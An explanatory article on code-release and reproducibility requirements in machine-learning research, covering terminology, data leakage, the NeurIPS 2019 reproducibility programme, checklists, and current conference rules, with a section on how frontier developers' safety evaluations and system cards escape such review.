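# Code release and reproducibility requirements for AI research and safety evaluations

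## What does it mean to require that AI results be reproducible?

A reproducibility requirement obliges researchers to publish enough about an experiment for other people to obtain the same result. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, that usually means publishing the code, the data and the settings of each run. The field's two largest conferences adopted formal policies on code in 2019, and many journals have similar rules. A newer question is whether such rules could also govern the tests that commercial developers run on their most capable models before release. The result of those tests is a judgement that a model is safe enough to sell, and developers don't publish much of the code behind it.

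The idea predates machine learning's interest in it. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout. From at least 1990, Claerbout required his doctoral students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could rebuild the calculations and figures with a single command. Geophysicists need software to turn seismic recordings into a picture of the earth's subsurface, so a paper that included the picture but not the software left out most of the work. The statistician David Donoho adopted the practice, and in 1995 he and Buckheit wrote that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software and instructions that generated the figures. This description closely fits machine learning, where a typical paper's central claim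 is a score computed by a program.

### Same data or new, same code or new

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports on the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme. It sorts the ways a second team can check a result by whether that team uses the same data and whether it uses the same code and analysis.

| | Same data | Different data |
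|---|---|---|
| Same code and analysis | Reproducible | Replicable |
| Different code or analysis | Robust | Generalisable |

Suppose researchers train a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories, to sort social media posts by the mental health condition they suggest. A second team that reruns the original scripts on the original posts tests whether the result is reproducible. Running those scripts on newly collected posts tests whether the result is replicable. Writing a new classifier from the paper's description and training it on the original posts tests whether the result is robust. Using both new posts and a new program tests whether the finding generalises. Pineau and colleagues consider a change of computer too small to count as a change of method.

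For most purposes, the important distinction is between the top left cell and the other three. From here on, reproducibility means obtaining the reported result again with the original code and data. Replication means testing the same claim with new code, new data or both.

Many authors use "reproduce" and "replicate" differently, some in opposite senses. Barba found that part of the literature draws no distinction, that the predominant usage reserves "reproduce" for rerunning the original authors' materials, and that a third group calls that "replicate". The swapped usage appears to have started with a 2009 machine learning workshop paper by Drummond, who gave little justification beyond thinking it reasonable. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, adopted the swapped definitions in 2016 for the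 badges it awards to papers whose code has passed a check. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) interchanged the two definitions to match usage outside computing. ACM left the original documents unaltered, so a paper from 2018 may still carry the word "replicated" for what ACM now calls "reproduced".

Researchers also use "reproducibility" more broadly. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found that they covered eight different subjects. Only 16.8% dealt mainly with whether a different team could get the result from the authors' code and data. A larger share, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two models is better, a statistical question that would remain even if every author released everything. Readers of claims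 that AI has a "reproducibility crisis" therefore need to check what the writer counted.

### From released code to a true claim

The phrase "the code is available" does not distinguish between four things, none of which guarantees the next: the code has been released, it runs, it returns the reported number, and the claim is true.

A requirement to release artefacts can demand very little. An artefact is anything besides the paper that a result depends on, such as code, data, prompts, logs or a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Available Badges*, a sysartifacts guide for computer-systems conferences, describes a badge for papers whose artefacts are in a permanent public repository. Papers can earn the badge even if their artefacts are undocumented, incorrect or do not work. Papers also differ in how much they release. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) distinguishes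 between papers with no code, papers that provide the trained model and the code for running it, and papers that also provide the training code. Someone who has only the trained model can hardly tell what data it was trained on.

*Artifact Review and Badging* (ACM, 2020) reserves the "functional" badge for artefacts that an independent reviewer finds documented, consistent with the paper, complete and executable. Only the reviewers need access to the artefacts, so a company could in principle pass such a check with code it never publishes.

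Code may run and still produce a different number from the one in the paper. Training often starts from random values, and different hardware rounds arithmetic differently, so two runs of the same code may differ in the last digits. ACM therefore accepts results that agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, provided that the difference doesn't change the paper's main claims. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) distinguishes three cases, in which a second team gets the same outcome, a different outcome that supports the same analysis, or only the same interpretation. Omitted code can cause larger gaps. Hicsonmez and colleagues report from their own experience that some papers reach their best scores through extra processing at test time, which the public code leaves out.

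The remaining question is whether a result is true, and the social media classifier is a useful example because researchers have measured how large the error can be. Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how it will do on new cases. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* compares two ways of preparing a collection of long posts in six categories. The usual order, which it calls naive, is to cut the posts into chunks, copy chunks from the rarer categories to give them more weight, and only then split everything into training and test sets. Copies of the same chunk end up in both sets, so the model can score well by recognising text it has already seen.

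On a scale where 1 is perfect, XGBoost, a popular method, scored 0.960 under the naive order and 0.670 once the leak was fixed. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, fell only from 0.686 to 0.658. The leak had therefore produced nearly all of XGBoost's apparent lead, which shrank from 0.274 to 0.012.

Now suppose a team had published the 0.960 and released everything. A stranger downloads the code, runs it and gets 0.960. The result is fully reproducible, but the claim that the classifier recognises conditions in new posts this well is false. Running the same scripts on a fresh collection of posts would not expose the error either, because the scripts would again copy the posts before splitting them. A test on posts that never entered the pipeline would expose it, as would a reader who notices in the code that the copying comes before the split.

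That reader is the best argument for releasing code even when a rerun proves nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields in which leakage had affected 294 papers. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers and would have missed faults in the code. They also reworked studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars far better than logistic regression. In the preprint of that work, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe what had leaked. One study filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two reused a dataset with that kind of filling already in it, and a fourth fed the model variables that stood in for the outcome. After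 correction the advantage of the complex models disappeared in every case, and no reader could have caught the errors from the papers alone. (Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if its authors also analysed the data correctly. By that definition the leaky classifier fails. By the narrower one in use here it passes.)

Sound code can also produce a number that means little. Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, reanalysed gene-expression data from the blood of pregnant women in Calgary and posted their scripts. On a measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, their best model scored 0.99 on the women it had trained on, 0.54 on other women from the same group and 0.50 on women in Detroit. The same analysis produced all three scores, so a paper that reported only the 0.99 would have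 misled readers even if its code had no bugs.

Verifiability means being able to check that a reported number came from the stated experiment, even if outsiders cannot rerun it. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors give reviewers the logs of their runs, the model's raw outputs, and the short program that turns those outputs into a score. They concede that an author could forge the outputs and that logs do not fully rule out leakage. The procedure does catch mistakes in calculating and copying numbers, and it makes fabricating results more laborious.

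### How strong a requirement can be

Requirements also differ in strictness, and the mildest are not binding. In 2019, the International Conference on Machine Learning told authors that it would "highly encourage" them to submit code and would consider the availability of code in its decisions. NeurIPS went slightly further that year, announcing that it would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that present experiments on a new algorithm, as Pineau and colleagues record.

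The *Transparency Guidelines* of Methodology, a journal of research methods, set a comply-or-explain rule under which authors must post their code in a trusted repository or declare an exception when they submit. How much such a rule achieves depends on which explanations the editors accept. By contrast, the journal will not publish an article until the author properly cites its data and materials.

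The strictest requirements are those that someone other than the author checks. The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, on which journals in many disciplines model their policies, provide for such checks. *TOP 2025*, the current version (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026), lets researchers disclose whether their code is available, share and cite it, or have an independent party certify that they deposited and documented it properly. Certification covers only the deposit. In a separate practice, an independent party confirms that the same data and procedures reproduce the reported results. The 2015 version included that test in its strictest rules on code and data, and users found the combination hard to interpret.

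Rules differ in how strict they are and in what they require, and a strict rule may require something modest. At the supercomputing conference SC, every submitted paper must come with a description of its artefacts, but evaluation of those artefacts is optional. SC22's *AD/AE Appendix Process Badges* set out this division for 2022, and SC25 kept it. The strictest rule is also not always the best. Grant and colleagues regret that the ranked levels of 2015 gave the impression that more stringency was always preferable. Certification takes the most resources to carry out, and they ask adopters of the guidelines to allow appropriate exceptions.

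### Safety evaluations and the reports that carry them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities, behaves badly or has adequate safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run the evaluations with the highest stakes. Suppose one of them wants to know whether its new model could break into a corporate network. Its staff build a set of practice networks. Software called a harness gives the model each task and the tools to attempt it, runs the model until it succeeds or reaches a set limit, and scores the attempt.

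The score depends on elicitation as well as the model. Elicitation is how testers try to draw out what the model can do, including their choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and any fine-tuning (additional training for the purpose). Testers also choose a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model's weights. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and the one they test may differ from the one they release. An outsider would need the same tasks, harness, elicitation and checkpoint to reproduce the result in the strict sense.

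Safety evaluations can have the opposite problem from the leaky classifier, a reproducible score that is too low. Researchers usually want a high score, but a developer testing for a dangerous capability has reason to welcome a low one, because it supports release. If the harness stops the model too early, or the prompt confuses it, rerunning the test will reproduce the low score, but the conclusion that the model lacks the capability may still be wrong.

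Developers publish these results alongside the model in a system card, also called a model card or model report. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card in 2019 with a more modest aim. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that it was meant to get developers to state a model's intended uses and report how well it performed for different groups of people.

A company can publish a system card without the outside approval that a research paper needs to appear in a journal or at a conference, though the two documents can look much alike. Journals and conferences send papers to researchers outside the team, who may demand changes or advise rejection. These reviewers do not necessarily rerun anything (the NeurIPS policy of 2019 did not expect them to use the code in judging a paper), but the venue can set conditions for publication and reject papers that break its rules. Apart from what the law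 requires, a company decides which tests its system card describes, in how much detail and when. Outsiders who take part in the testing usually do so at the company's invitation. A rule about the code behind a system card would therefore have to be enforced through something other than editorial review, such as a statute, a contract with outside testers or the company's own public commitments.

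## How did machine-learning conferences come to ask for code?

Researchers want to publish at the leading conferences, so the organisers can set conditions for publication. Before 2019, hardly any of these conditions concerned code. In 2018, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) told authors only that they could upload up to 100 megabytes of supplementary material, such as proofs, data or source code.

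By then the field had begun to worry about its results. In February 2018, the journal Science covered the New Orleans meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) under the headline *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*. The people who wrote the NeurIPS rules a year later cited two papers from that meeting. One showed how unstable some results were, and the other showed how little authors documented.

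### Unstable results and missing details

The first paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), studied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It used four popular algorithms to train simulated robots to move, and varied the experimental conditions.

Henderson and colleagues tested how much chance affects results by running an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard statistical test found a highly significant difference between the two learning curves (p = 0.0016). A researcher comparing a new method with TRPO over five runs each could therefore mistake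 chance for an improvement.

That is one split of ten runs on one task, and the problem was worse on some tasks than others. On Hopper, where TRPO's results were steadier, the team's own analysis suggested that five runs were enough. But *How Many Random Seeds* (2018), a follow-up on the statistics, points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer, as did Henderson and colleagues themselves. Some researchers also ran several trials and reported only the best. With so few runs, even a large lead can be unreliable. On a walking task, the algorithm ACKTR beat another, DDPG, by 44%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81% worse to 112% better.

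Results also depended on which implementation of an algorithm researchers used. Researchers compare a new algorithm with existing methods, called baselines, and often write their own versions of them. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO under the same settings. On HalfCheetah the original code scored 1,939, a second version 834 and a third 205, but on Hopper the third version scored highest. Papers often left out the differences between such versions. The settings, known as hyperparameters, could matter just as much. With a larger network, the average score of the PPO algorithm on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61, though Henderson and colleagues note that a larger network may need other settings changed too.

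Publishing the code for two implementations of TRPO that disagree would let a reader look for the reason. But published code would not show that a result depends on five lucky seeds, because rerunning it with the same seeds would give the same result. Henderson and colleagues therefore asked for more runs and significance tests as well as code and complete settings.

The second paper, Gundersen and Kjensmo's *State of the Art* (2018), measured how well AI research was documented. They sampled 400 papers from four meetings of AAAI and the International Joint Conference on AI between 2013 and 2016. For the 325 that reported experiments, they recorded whether each paper documented 16 items, including the research question, the training data, the hardware and the source code. No paper documented all 16. On average, papers documented about a quarter of the items, and the share rose slightly from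 21% in the earlier meetings to 27% in 2016. According to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers are struggling to replicate AI studies* (2018), only 6% of the papers shared code and a little over half gave pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-plain language.

Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded that documentation practices made most of the results irreproducible, but their survey can't fully support that because they didn't try to rerun anything. For six of the 16 items, they also gave credit only for an explicit mention, so a paper that made its aim clear without calling it a goal or an objective could lose the point. That partly explains why only 6% of the papers were counted as stating their research questions and 5% their hypotheses, figures Gundersen recalls in a later essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*.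 Researchers can rerun a program even if the paper never uses the word "hypothesis", but the figure for code is harder to dismiss.

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook and a co-author of the Henderson paper, raised the matter in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2018. The slides *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019) give figures for 50 reinforcement learning papers published in 2018 at three leading conferences. Of these papers, 55% linked to code, a higher share than in the older survey, and 5% used significance tests. Authors gave all the hyperparameters for their own algorithm in 90% of papers but for the baselines in only 60%, so readers often could not see how the baselines had been set up.

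### What NeurIPS asked for in 2019

NeurIPS appointed Pineau as its first Reproducibility Chair for the 2019 conference. The reproducibility programme consisted of a code policy, a checklist for authors, and a challenge that invited outsiders to test accepted papers.

Under the code policy, the organisers expected authors to submit code for new algorithms but did not require it. The deadline was 27 October 2019, when the camera-ready (final) versions were due, so nobody had to show code to get a paper accepted. As Pineau and colleagues record, authors could submit a fresh implementation of their algorithm in place of the code that had produced the results. They could also submit code that would not run because it depended on private data, unusual hardware or commercial software, provided they explained what was missing.

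An author could therefore comply in full and still leave others unable to obtain the reported number. The organisers wanted an official implementation of each new method, rather than a record of the experiment. An official version helps reduce the confusion over baselines, since later researchers can all compare against the same program. But the three versions of TRPO show that a rewritten program may not get the same score as the original.

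The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had tried a similar policy a few months earlier, with more emphasis on review. Its programme chairs, Chaudhuri and Salakhutdinov, wrote in their *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy* that code was optional and would count as extra evidence for a paper's results. They accepted detailed pseudocode as code and promised extra visibility to papers submitted with code. Reviewers had to keep the code confidential and delete it afterwards.

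Pineau and colleagues compare the results with those of the previous year.

| Conference | Instruction to authors | Code at submission | Code at camera-ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | May upload code as supplementary material | No figure | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for new algorithms, not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The rise is large for a rule without penalties, and Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy was sufficient for the time being. Others at the time also favored encouragement over a requirement, a position taken in the hunch.net blog post *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*. The table can't show how much of the rise the policies caused, because there was no comparison group and code sharing may already have been increasing before anyone asked for it.

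Most of these figures are also self-reported. The NeurIPS 2019 percentages come from authors' checklist answers. The organisers could partly check the answers given at submission because they had asked reviewers whether code came with the paper. Among submissions whose authors said they had supplied code, at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5%. The remaining claims were not necessarily false, since some reviewers may have overlooked a link, but confirmed submissions made up only about 29% of all submissions. Pineau and colleagues report no similar check on the 74.4%.

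Reviewers used the code more than expected under the policy. In 5,298 cases, a reviewer reported that a paper came with code. Reviewers looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases (43%) and said it helped with the review in 1,315 (about a quarter). It is unclear from their answers whether anyone ran it. In another 3,881 cases, the reviewer had no code and wished for it. Similarly, VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2019) reported that more than half of the people judging papers for ICML found code helpful.

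Papers with code at submission also received higher scores from reviewers, and the association was far too strong to be due to chance. This doesn't show that the code raised the scores, because teams with time to clean up their code for release probably also had time to write a better paper.

### The checklist

The code policy left authors a choice, but they had to fill in the checklist when they submitted the paper and again with the final version. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2019) told authors that reviewers would see the answers. For each item, authors chose "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment, and "no" was an acceptable answer.

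Pineau and colleagues based the form largely on one that Nature used for the life sciences, and they cite the checklists of pilots and surgeons as precedents. They had tried an earlier version on the final papers of NeurIPS 2018. The 2019 version had three groups of items. For an algorithm, authors said whether they had described it clearly, analysed its complexity (how much time, memory or data it needs) and linked to code with a list of the other software it required. For a theoretical claim, they said whether they had stated it, explained its assumptions and proved it. The longest group, on experiments, covered the source of the data, any data left out, the split between training and testing, the hyperparameters tried and how authors chose among them, the number of runs, the variation in results, and the computers used.

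Several of these items address problems that Henderson and colleagues raised, and authors' replies were weakest on variation. Authors said they had clearly described their algorithm or model in 97% of submissions and defined the measures they reported in 87%. Only 49% claimed clearly defined error bars, which show how far a result might move from run to run, while 15% answered "no" and 36% "not applicable". Mainly theoretical papers made up about 9% of submissions, so they can account for at most a quarter of the "not applicable" answers. Many authors with experiments evidently thought run-to-run variation didn't apply to their work, more than a year after the TRPO demonstration.

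In 34% of responses, reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate the paper. For many items, papers whose authors answered "yes" had a higher acceptance rate, but Pineau and colleagues caution that the paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations might explain this. They left open how accurate the answers were, and said they had no conclusive evidence that any part of the programme had raised quality. The checklist may have reminded some authors to calculate error bars, but others may have ticked "yes" without doing so.

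### Four objections to asking for code

The organisers heard four objections more often than others, and Pineau and colleagues give a reply to each.

Some data has to stay private, especially in medicine and finance. The organisers suggested that authors with such data add results on a public dataset. Outsiders can then test the method, but they still cannot check the result on the private data, which may be the one that matters. Privacy is a much weaker objection to releasing code, since a program can usually be published without the data it ran on. Chaudhuri and Salakhutdinov invited ICML authors to send a toy or simulated dataset so that reviewers could see how the code worked. But Pineau and colleagues were not aiming for full compliance, and they gave a script for preparing confidential data as an example of code that might reasonably stay private.

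Companies were concerned about releasing proprietary code, which may contain trade secrets or depend on internal libraries. The organisers responded with figures from the conference, which showed that industry authors supplied code less often than academics at submission, but that most reported having supplied it by the final deadline. Industry papers also had a higher acceptance rate than academic ones. This is good evidence that a voluntary policy did not drive companies away, but poor evidence about the effect of a compulsory one, since any company that wanted to withhold its code could do so and still publish. The high acceptance rate could even suggest that withholding code did little to hurt companies' chances of acceptance. The figures also don't cover research that companies have no wish to publish at a conference.

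The third objection was cost. Some experiments need so much computing that neither reviewers nor most other researchers could repeat them, whatever the authors release. Pineau and colleagues answered that other teams had reproduced two famous examples, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months or even weeks. But their fame gave well-equipped teams a strong reason to try, and an equally expensive experiment that attracts less attention may never be repeated. A rule that relied on reviewers to repeat large experiments would therefore fail. The objection doesn't count against releasing the code, though, because a reader could find a leak like the one in the social media classifier without any computing budget.

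The last objection was that sharing code spreads its mistakes. Anyone who reruns a faulty program repeats the fault, as with the leaky classifier, but a researcher who writes a new program from the paper's description might get a different answer and discover the fault. The organisers agreed that this kind of replication is valuable. They replied that code still helps people check or rebuild a method, since checking a result is far easier than producing one from scratch.

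The reply is sound, and Henderson and colleagues' experiments strengthen it. When a new program gives a different answer, the original may have been wrong, or the new one may differ in some detail missing from the paper. Without the original code, it is hard to tell which. Edward Raff tried to replicate 255 papers and succeeded far more often when the original authors helped, which also suggests that papers often leave out something necessary. The objection is valid only as a warning against treating a successful rerun as confirmation of the finding.

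All four objections are stronger against demanding a complete rerun than against asking for code, which is all NeurIPS had done. In 2020 NeurIPS extended the policy to papers that present new datasets, and submission remained "expected but not enforced".

### From a class project to a conference track

The third part of the programme, the reproducibility challenge, was older than the other two. Pineau had started it in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which posts submitted papers online while they are still under review. Anyone could pick a paper, try to reproduce its results and question the authors on a public message board. The timing also suited university teachers, and most participants were graduate students doing a final course project. Participants claimed 123 of the 981 submitted papers in the first year and 90 papers in the second.

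The organisers moved the 2019 challenge to NeurIPS and, as they announced in *Reproducibility Challenge @ NeurIPS 2019* (2019), switched from submitted papers to accepted ones. The challenge opened just after the deadline for final versions, so participants could use any code the authors had released and knew whom to ask for help. Teams from 63 universities and 10 industrial laboratories claimed 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted. NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 reports and chose a small number for ReScience, a journal for reproductions of computational research.

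These reports cannot provide a success rate for machine learning, because the participants chose their own papers, and a student with one term and a limited computing budget is unlikely to choose the most expensive to reproduce. Pineau and colleagues also declined to give papers a "reproducibility score", because a single score could not convey the detail in most reports, which described what the participants had tried and how closely they could reproduce a paper's methods, results and claims. Such detail helps someone who wants to build on the paper, but it gives a conference no simple basis for a rule.

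In later years, the challenge's organisers mostly looked for ways to reward the work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) explains that machine-learning researchers prize novelty, and someone who spends months checking another researcher's result has no new method or record score to present. In 2022 and 2023 the organisers of the challenge, by then called the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, arranged for participants to present their papers at NeurIPS poster sessions. In 2023 they also moved publication from ReScience to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a better-known journal in the field. They held the challenge's first in-person conference at Princeton University in 2025. For 2026 NeurIPS has made the challenge an official track, with presentations in Sydney in December.

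Early participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. The organisers later came to prefer studies that also test a paper's claims on new data or in new settings (replication). They now invite work on AI tools that automate the checking.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the new track as an experiment. TMLR must accept a paper before it can enter the track, and the paper appears in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. Sharing code is "strongly recommended" but not required, although the track is for papers about whether other people's results can be reproduced.

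### How the checklist spread

The checklist spread more easily than the challenge because a conference could adopt it without recruiting anyone to do experiments. At the end of 2019, Pineau and Sinha planned to repeat the programme at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, and reported that other conferences were exploring variants. *On reproducible AI*, a set of recommendations for documenting AI research, also included an author checklist, with an example of how to satisfy each item.

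Conferences on language processing adapted the form to their own work. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for the 2021 meeting of the North American computational linguistics association, repeats many of the NeurIPS items, some almost word for word. It adds the number of parameters in each model and the average running time or energy cost, which help another team judge whether it has the resources to repeat the work. Authors also had to say whether they had named the languages in their data and described the instructions given to the people who labelled it. If they had tried many hyperparameters, they had to say whether they had reported the limits of the search as well as the best values, so readers could see how extensively they had searched for a good score. NAACL was no stricter than NeurIPS about code, recommending a link in the final version and welcoming one earlier.

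Gundersen wants journals to adopt structured forms too. He observes that their reviewers usually write in free form and that nobody enforces the guidelines they receive. He thinks publishers should only have to encourage the sharing of code and data, and he would leave enforcement to funding agencies, especially government ones, which can make sharing a condition of the grant.

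## What do conferences and journals require today, and who checks?

Most leading machine-learning conferences still treat code much as NeurIPS did in 2019. They encourage authors to submit it and let reviewers decide whether to open the files. Some venues now reject papers that lack a completed checklist, and a few require code for certain kinds of paper. Few venues have anyone run the code before publishing a paper.

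### What most authors have to submit

For its 2026 main track, NeurIPS requires authors to complete the checklist but only encourages them to upload code. Its checklist guidelines say it will desk reject (reject without review) papers that omit the checklist, but this penalty doesn't extend to the answers. The 2026 handbook tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors who are open about their paper's limitations. An author can therefore say that no code is available and still have the paper accepted.

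Authors who send code should include the training and evaluation programs and list the other software these need. As in 2019, they may send code that won't run on its own if they explain why. Dependence on a commercial library is an acceptable reason only if the library doesn't contain the algorithm that the paper claims as its contribution. Under the conference's code of ethics, every submission should include enough information to reproduce the results, and the organisers can revoke a publication for breaches. A description of the program can count as enough information, so authors don't have to release the program itself.

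ICML also encourages authors to share code, and announced that its 2026 decisions would take reproducibility and code availability into account. The same instructions let reviewers ignore supplementary material, which includes the code. Authors could therefore get credit for code that nobody opened. Hicsonmez and colleagues reasonably call the policy somewhat ambiguous.

Submitted code is also more likely to become public than it used to be. In 2019, ICML's reviewers had to delete it after the review, but ICML now publishes the original supplementary material of every accepted paper. At ICLR, code that authors upload with the paper or link to in the text becomes public even if the paper is rejected, because ICLR also publishes rejected papers. Authors can avoid this by posting a link that only the reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee the reviews) can see, which might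 suit a company willing to show its code only in confidence.

ICLR 2027, which took submissions in September 2026, recommends but does not require a one-paragraph reproducibility statement that points readers to the relevant details elsewhere in the paper. It does require authors to include a statement about their use of AI.

AAAI and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) give their checklists more weight. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that AAAI requires authors to complete the checklist when they submit, and that the assessment of it contributes to the final decision. For its January 2026 meeting, AAAI accepted code until three days after the paper deadline. JAIR desk rejects submissions with an incomplete checklist, though it only encourages authors to supply code.

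In 2026, CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, began requiring authors to submit a computing report that states what hardware they used. Those who also report costs and performance can win badges. The report helps another team judge whether it has the resources to repeat the work, but gives no evidence that the result is right.

The general AI conference IJCAI expects results to be reproducible in principle, so researchers with proprietary code must describe the algorithm well enough for someone else to reimplement it. Under its *Open Science Policies*, the software engineering conference ICSE asks authors for a section on data availability, but promises that those who decline to share will get the same review as everyone else.

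| Venue | Rule on code | Other documentation | Penalty or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Encouraged | Reproducibility statement recommended | No stated penalty for leaving either out |
| ICSE 2027 | Encouraged | Data availability section requested | Same review whether or not authors share |
| ICML 2026 | Encouraged | None in the author instructions | Availability counts in the decision |
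| IJCAI 2026 | Encouraged | Description that lets others rebuild the algorithm | Depends on whether reviewers are convinced |
| CVPR 2026 | Encouraged | Hardware report compulsory | Badges for fuller reports |
| AAAI 2026 | Optional | Checklist compulsory | Checklist counts in the decision |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Encouraged | Checklist compulsory | Desk rejection if it is missing |
| JAIR | Strongly encouraged | Checklist compulsory | Desk rejection if it is incomplete |
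| NeurIPS 2026, Evaluations and Datasets | Compulsory if the main contribution is reusable software | Metadata file for new datasets | Desk rejection or removal from the proceedings |

Conferences are strictest about rules that a clerk or a program can check. ICML automatically rejects papers whose main text exceeds eight pages, and ICLR desk rejects those over its own limit. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows desk rejection for any breach of the author instructions. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for computational linguistics conferences, also reserves the right to desk reject papers that break its rules, and complains that too many authors have papers rejected over minor issues they could easily have fixed. Inaccurate checklist answers are much harder to detect than a missing checklist or an extra page.

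### Where code is compulsory

NeurIPS is stricter in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which takes papers on how to test AI systems and papers that present new datasets. The track requires code at submission if the main contribution is software for others to reuse, such as a benchmark suite (a standard set of tests), an evaluation environment or a data generator. NeurIPS reasons that reviewers cannot evaluate claims about such a tool without inspecting it. The code must be documented and executable, and reviewers must be able to access it without asking the authors. The organisers can desk reject a paper that doesn't comply. For analytical or conceptual papers, authors may withhold code but must explain why, and reviewers judge whether the paper is detailed enough without it.

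NeurIPS softens the rule in its instructions to reviewers. Papers on evaluation tools must be rejected if code is missing "unless a convincing justification is provided". For benchmark papers, NeurIPS describes code as "strongly encouraged" and asks reviewers to weigh the authors' explanation if there is none, even though its call for papers lists benchmark suites among the artefacts that need code. In practice the rule is closer to a requirement to release code or explain why not, and much depends on whether the reviewer finds the explanation convincing.

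Accepted papers must have their code and datasets documented and public by the camera-ready deadline. Read literally, this rule also covers the analytical papers, which could be submitted without code. The consequences are clearer for data than for code. NeurIPS (2026) warns that it may remove a paper from the conference and the proceedings if the dataset isn't public by the deadline, or if the authors change the dataset so much after submission that the reviews no longer apply.

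The first of two exceptions to full public access is for sensitive data, such as medical records, which authors may release only to approved users. The restriction must serve the public good. The approval procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give approved users access quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a medical data repository whose users must first learn how to handle data about human subjects. Authors who restrict access for other reasons, such as to keep data behind a private transfer agreement, risk desk rejection.

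The second exception lets authors keep part of a test set secret. Public test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well by having seen the answers. Authors must describe the secret part in the paper, and the main contribution must be the part they release. Some safety evaluations would not qualify because most of their tasks are secret.

NeurIPS has already enforced a metadata requirement in this track. Submissions with new datasets must describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable format, and include details such as known biases and intended uses. After the 2026 deadline, the organisers checked for these files, desk rejected submissions that clearly failed the requirement, and asked reviewers to report any they had missed. Missing metadata is far easier to confirm than code that doesn't produce the reported result.

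### Who does the checking

The first check is the author's own statement. Authors can fill in a checklist quickly, and organisers only need to see that it's complete. To find out whether the answers are true, someone has to compare them with the paper and the code. AAAI added an AI-generated review to its process for the 2026 meeting. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) explains that the AI reviewer received only the anonymous paper. It therefore could not have compared the authors' answers with their code.

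Reviewers are volunteers with several papers to read in a few weeks (NeurIPS allowed four weeks in 2026), and López-Moreno and colleagues point out that they often lack the time or computers to repeat an experiment. In the NeurIPS main track, they don't have to read supplementary material, though they may ask for code during the discussion with authors. Hicsonmez and colleagues find that when reviewers at leading conferences do look at code, they mostly browse it for details missing from the paper.

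Reviewers in the Evaluations and Datasets track have more to do. They must verify that compulsory code is accessible, documented and executable, and they receive an automated report on each dataset's metadata. Nobody has vetted the code for security, so NeurIPS advises reviewers to run it on an isolated system. NeurIPS bans all use of AI in reviewing for this track, and main-track reviewers may not share code with any model the conference hasn't approved. These rules protect authors' confidentiality, but they also rule out what may be the quickest way to inspect a large program. Reviewers who find a fault can recommend rejection, but NeurIPS only asks them to check whether the code runs and doesn't ask them to compare its output with the paper.

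Artefact evaluation is more thorough because a separate committee does the work. At conferences of the ACM, a computing society, authors usually volunteer their artefacts, and committee members inspect or run them and award up to five badges, according to López-Moreno and colleagues. Three badges cover the artefacts. "Available" and "functional" have the meanings given earlier, and "reusable" means the artefacts are also especially well structured and easy to build on. The other two cover the findings. A paper earns "results reproduced" if a separate team gets the main results with the authors' artefacts, and "results replicated" if the team gets them without those artefacts.

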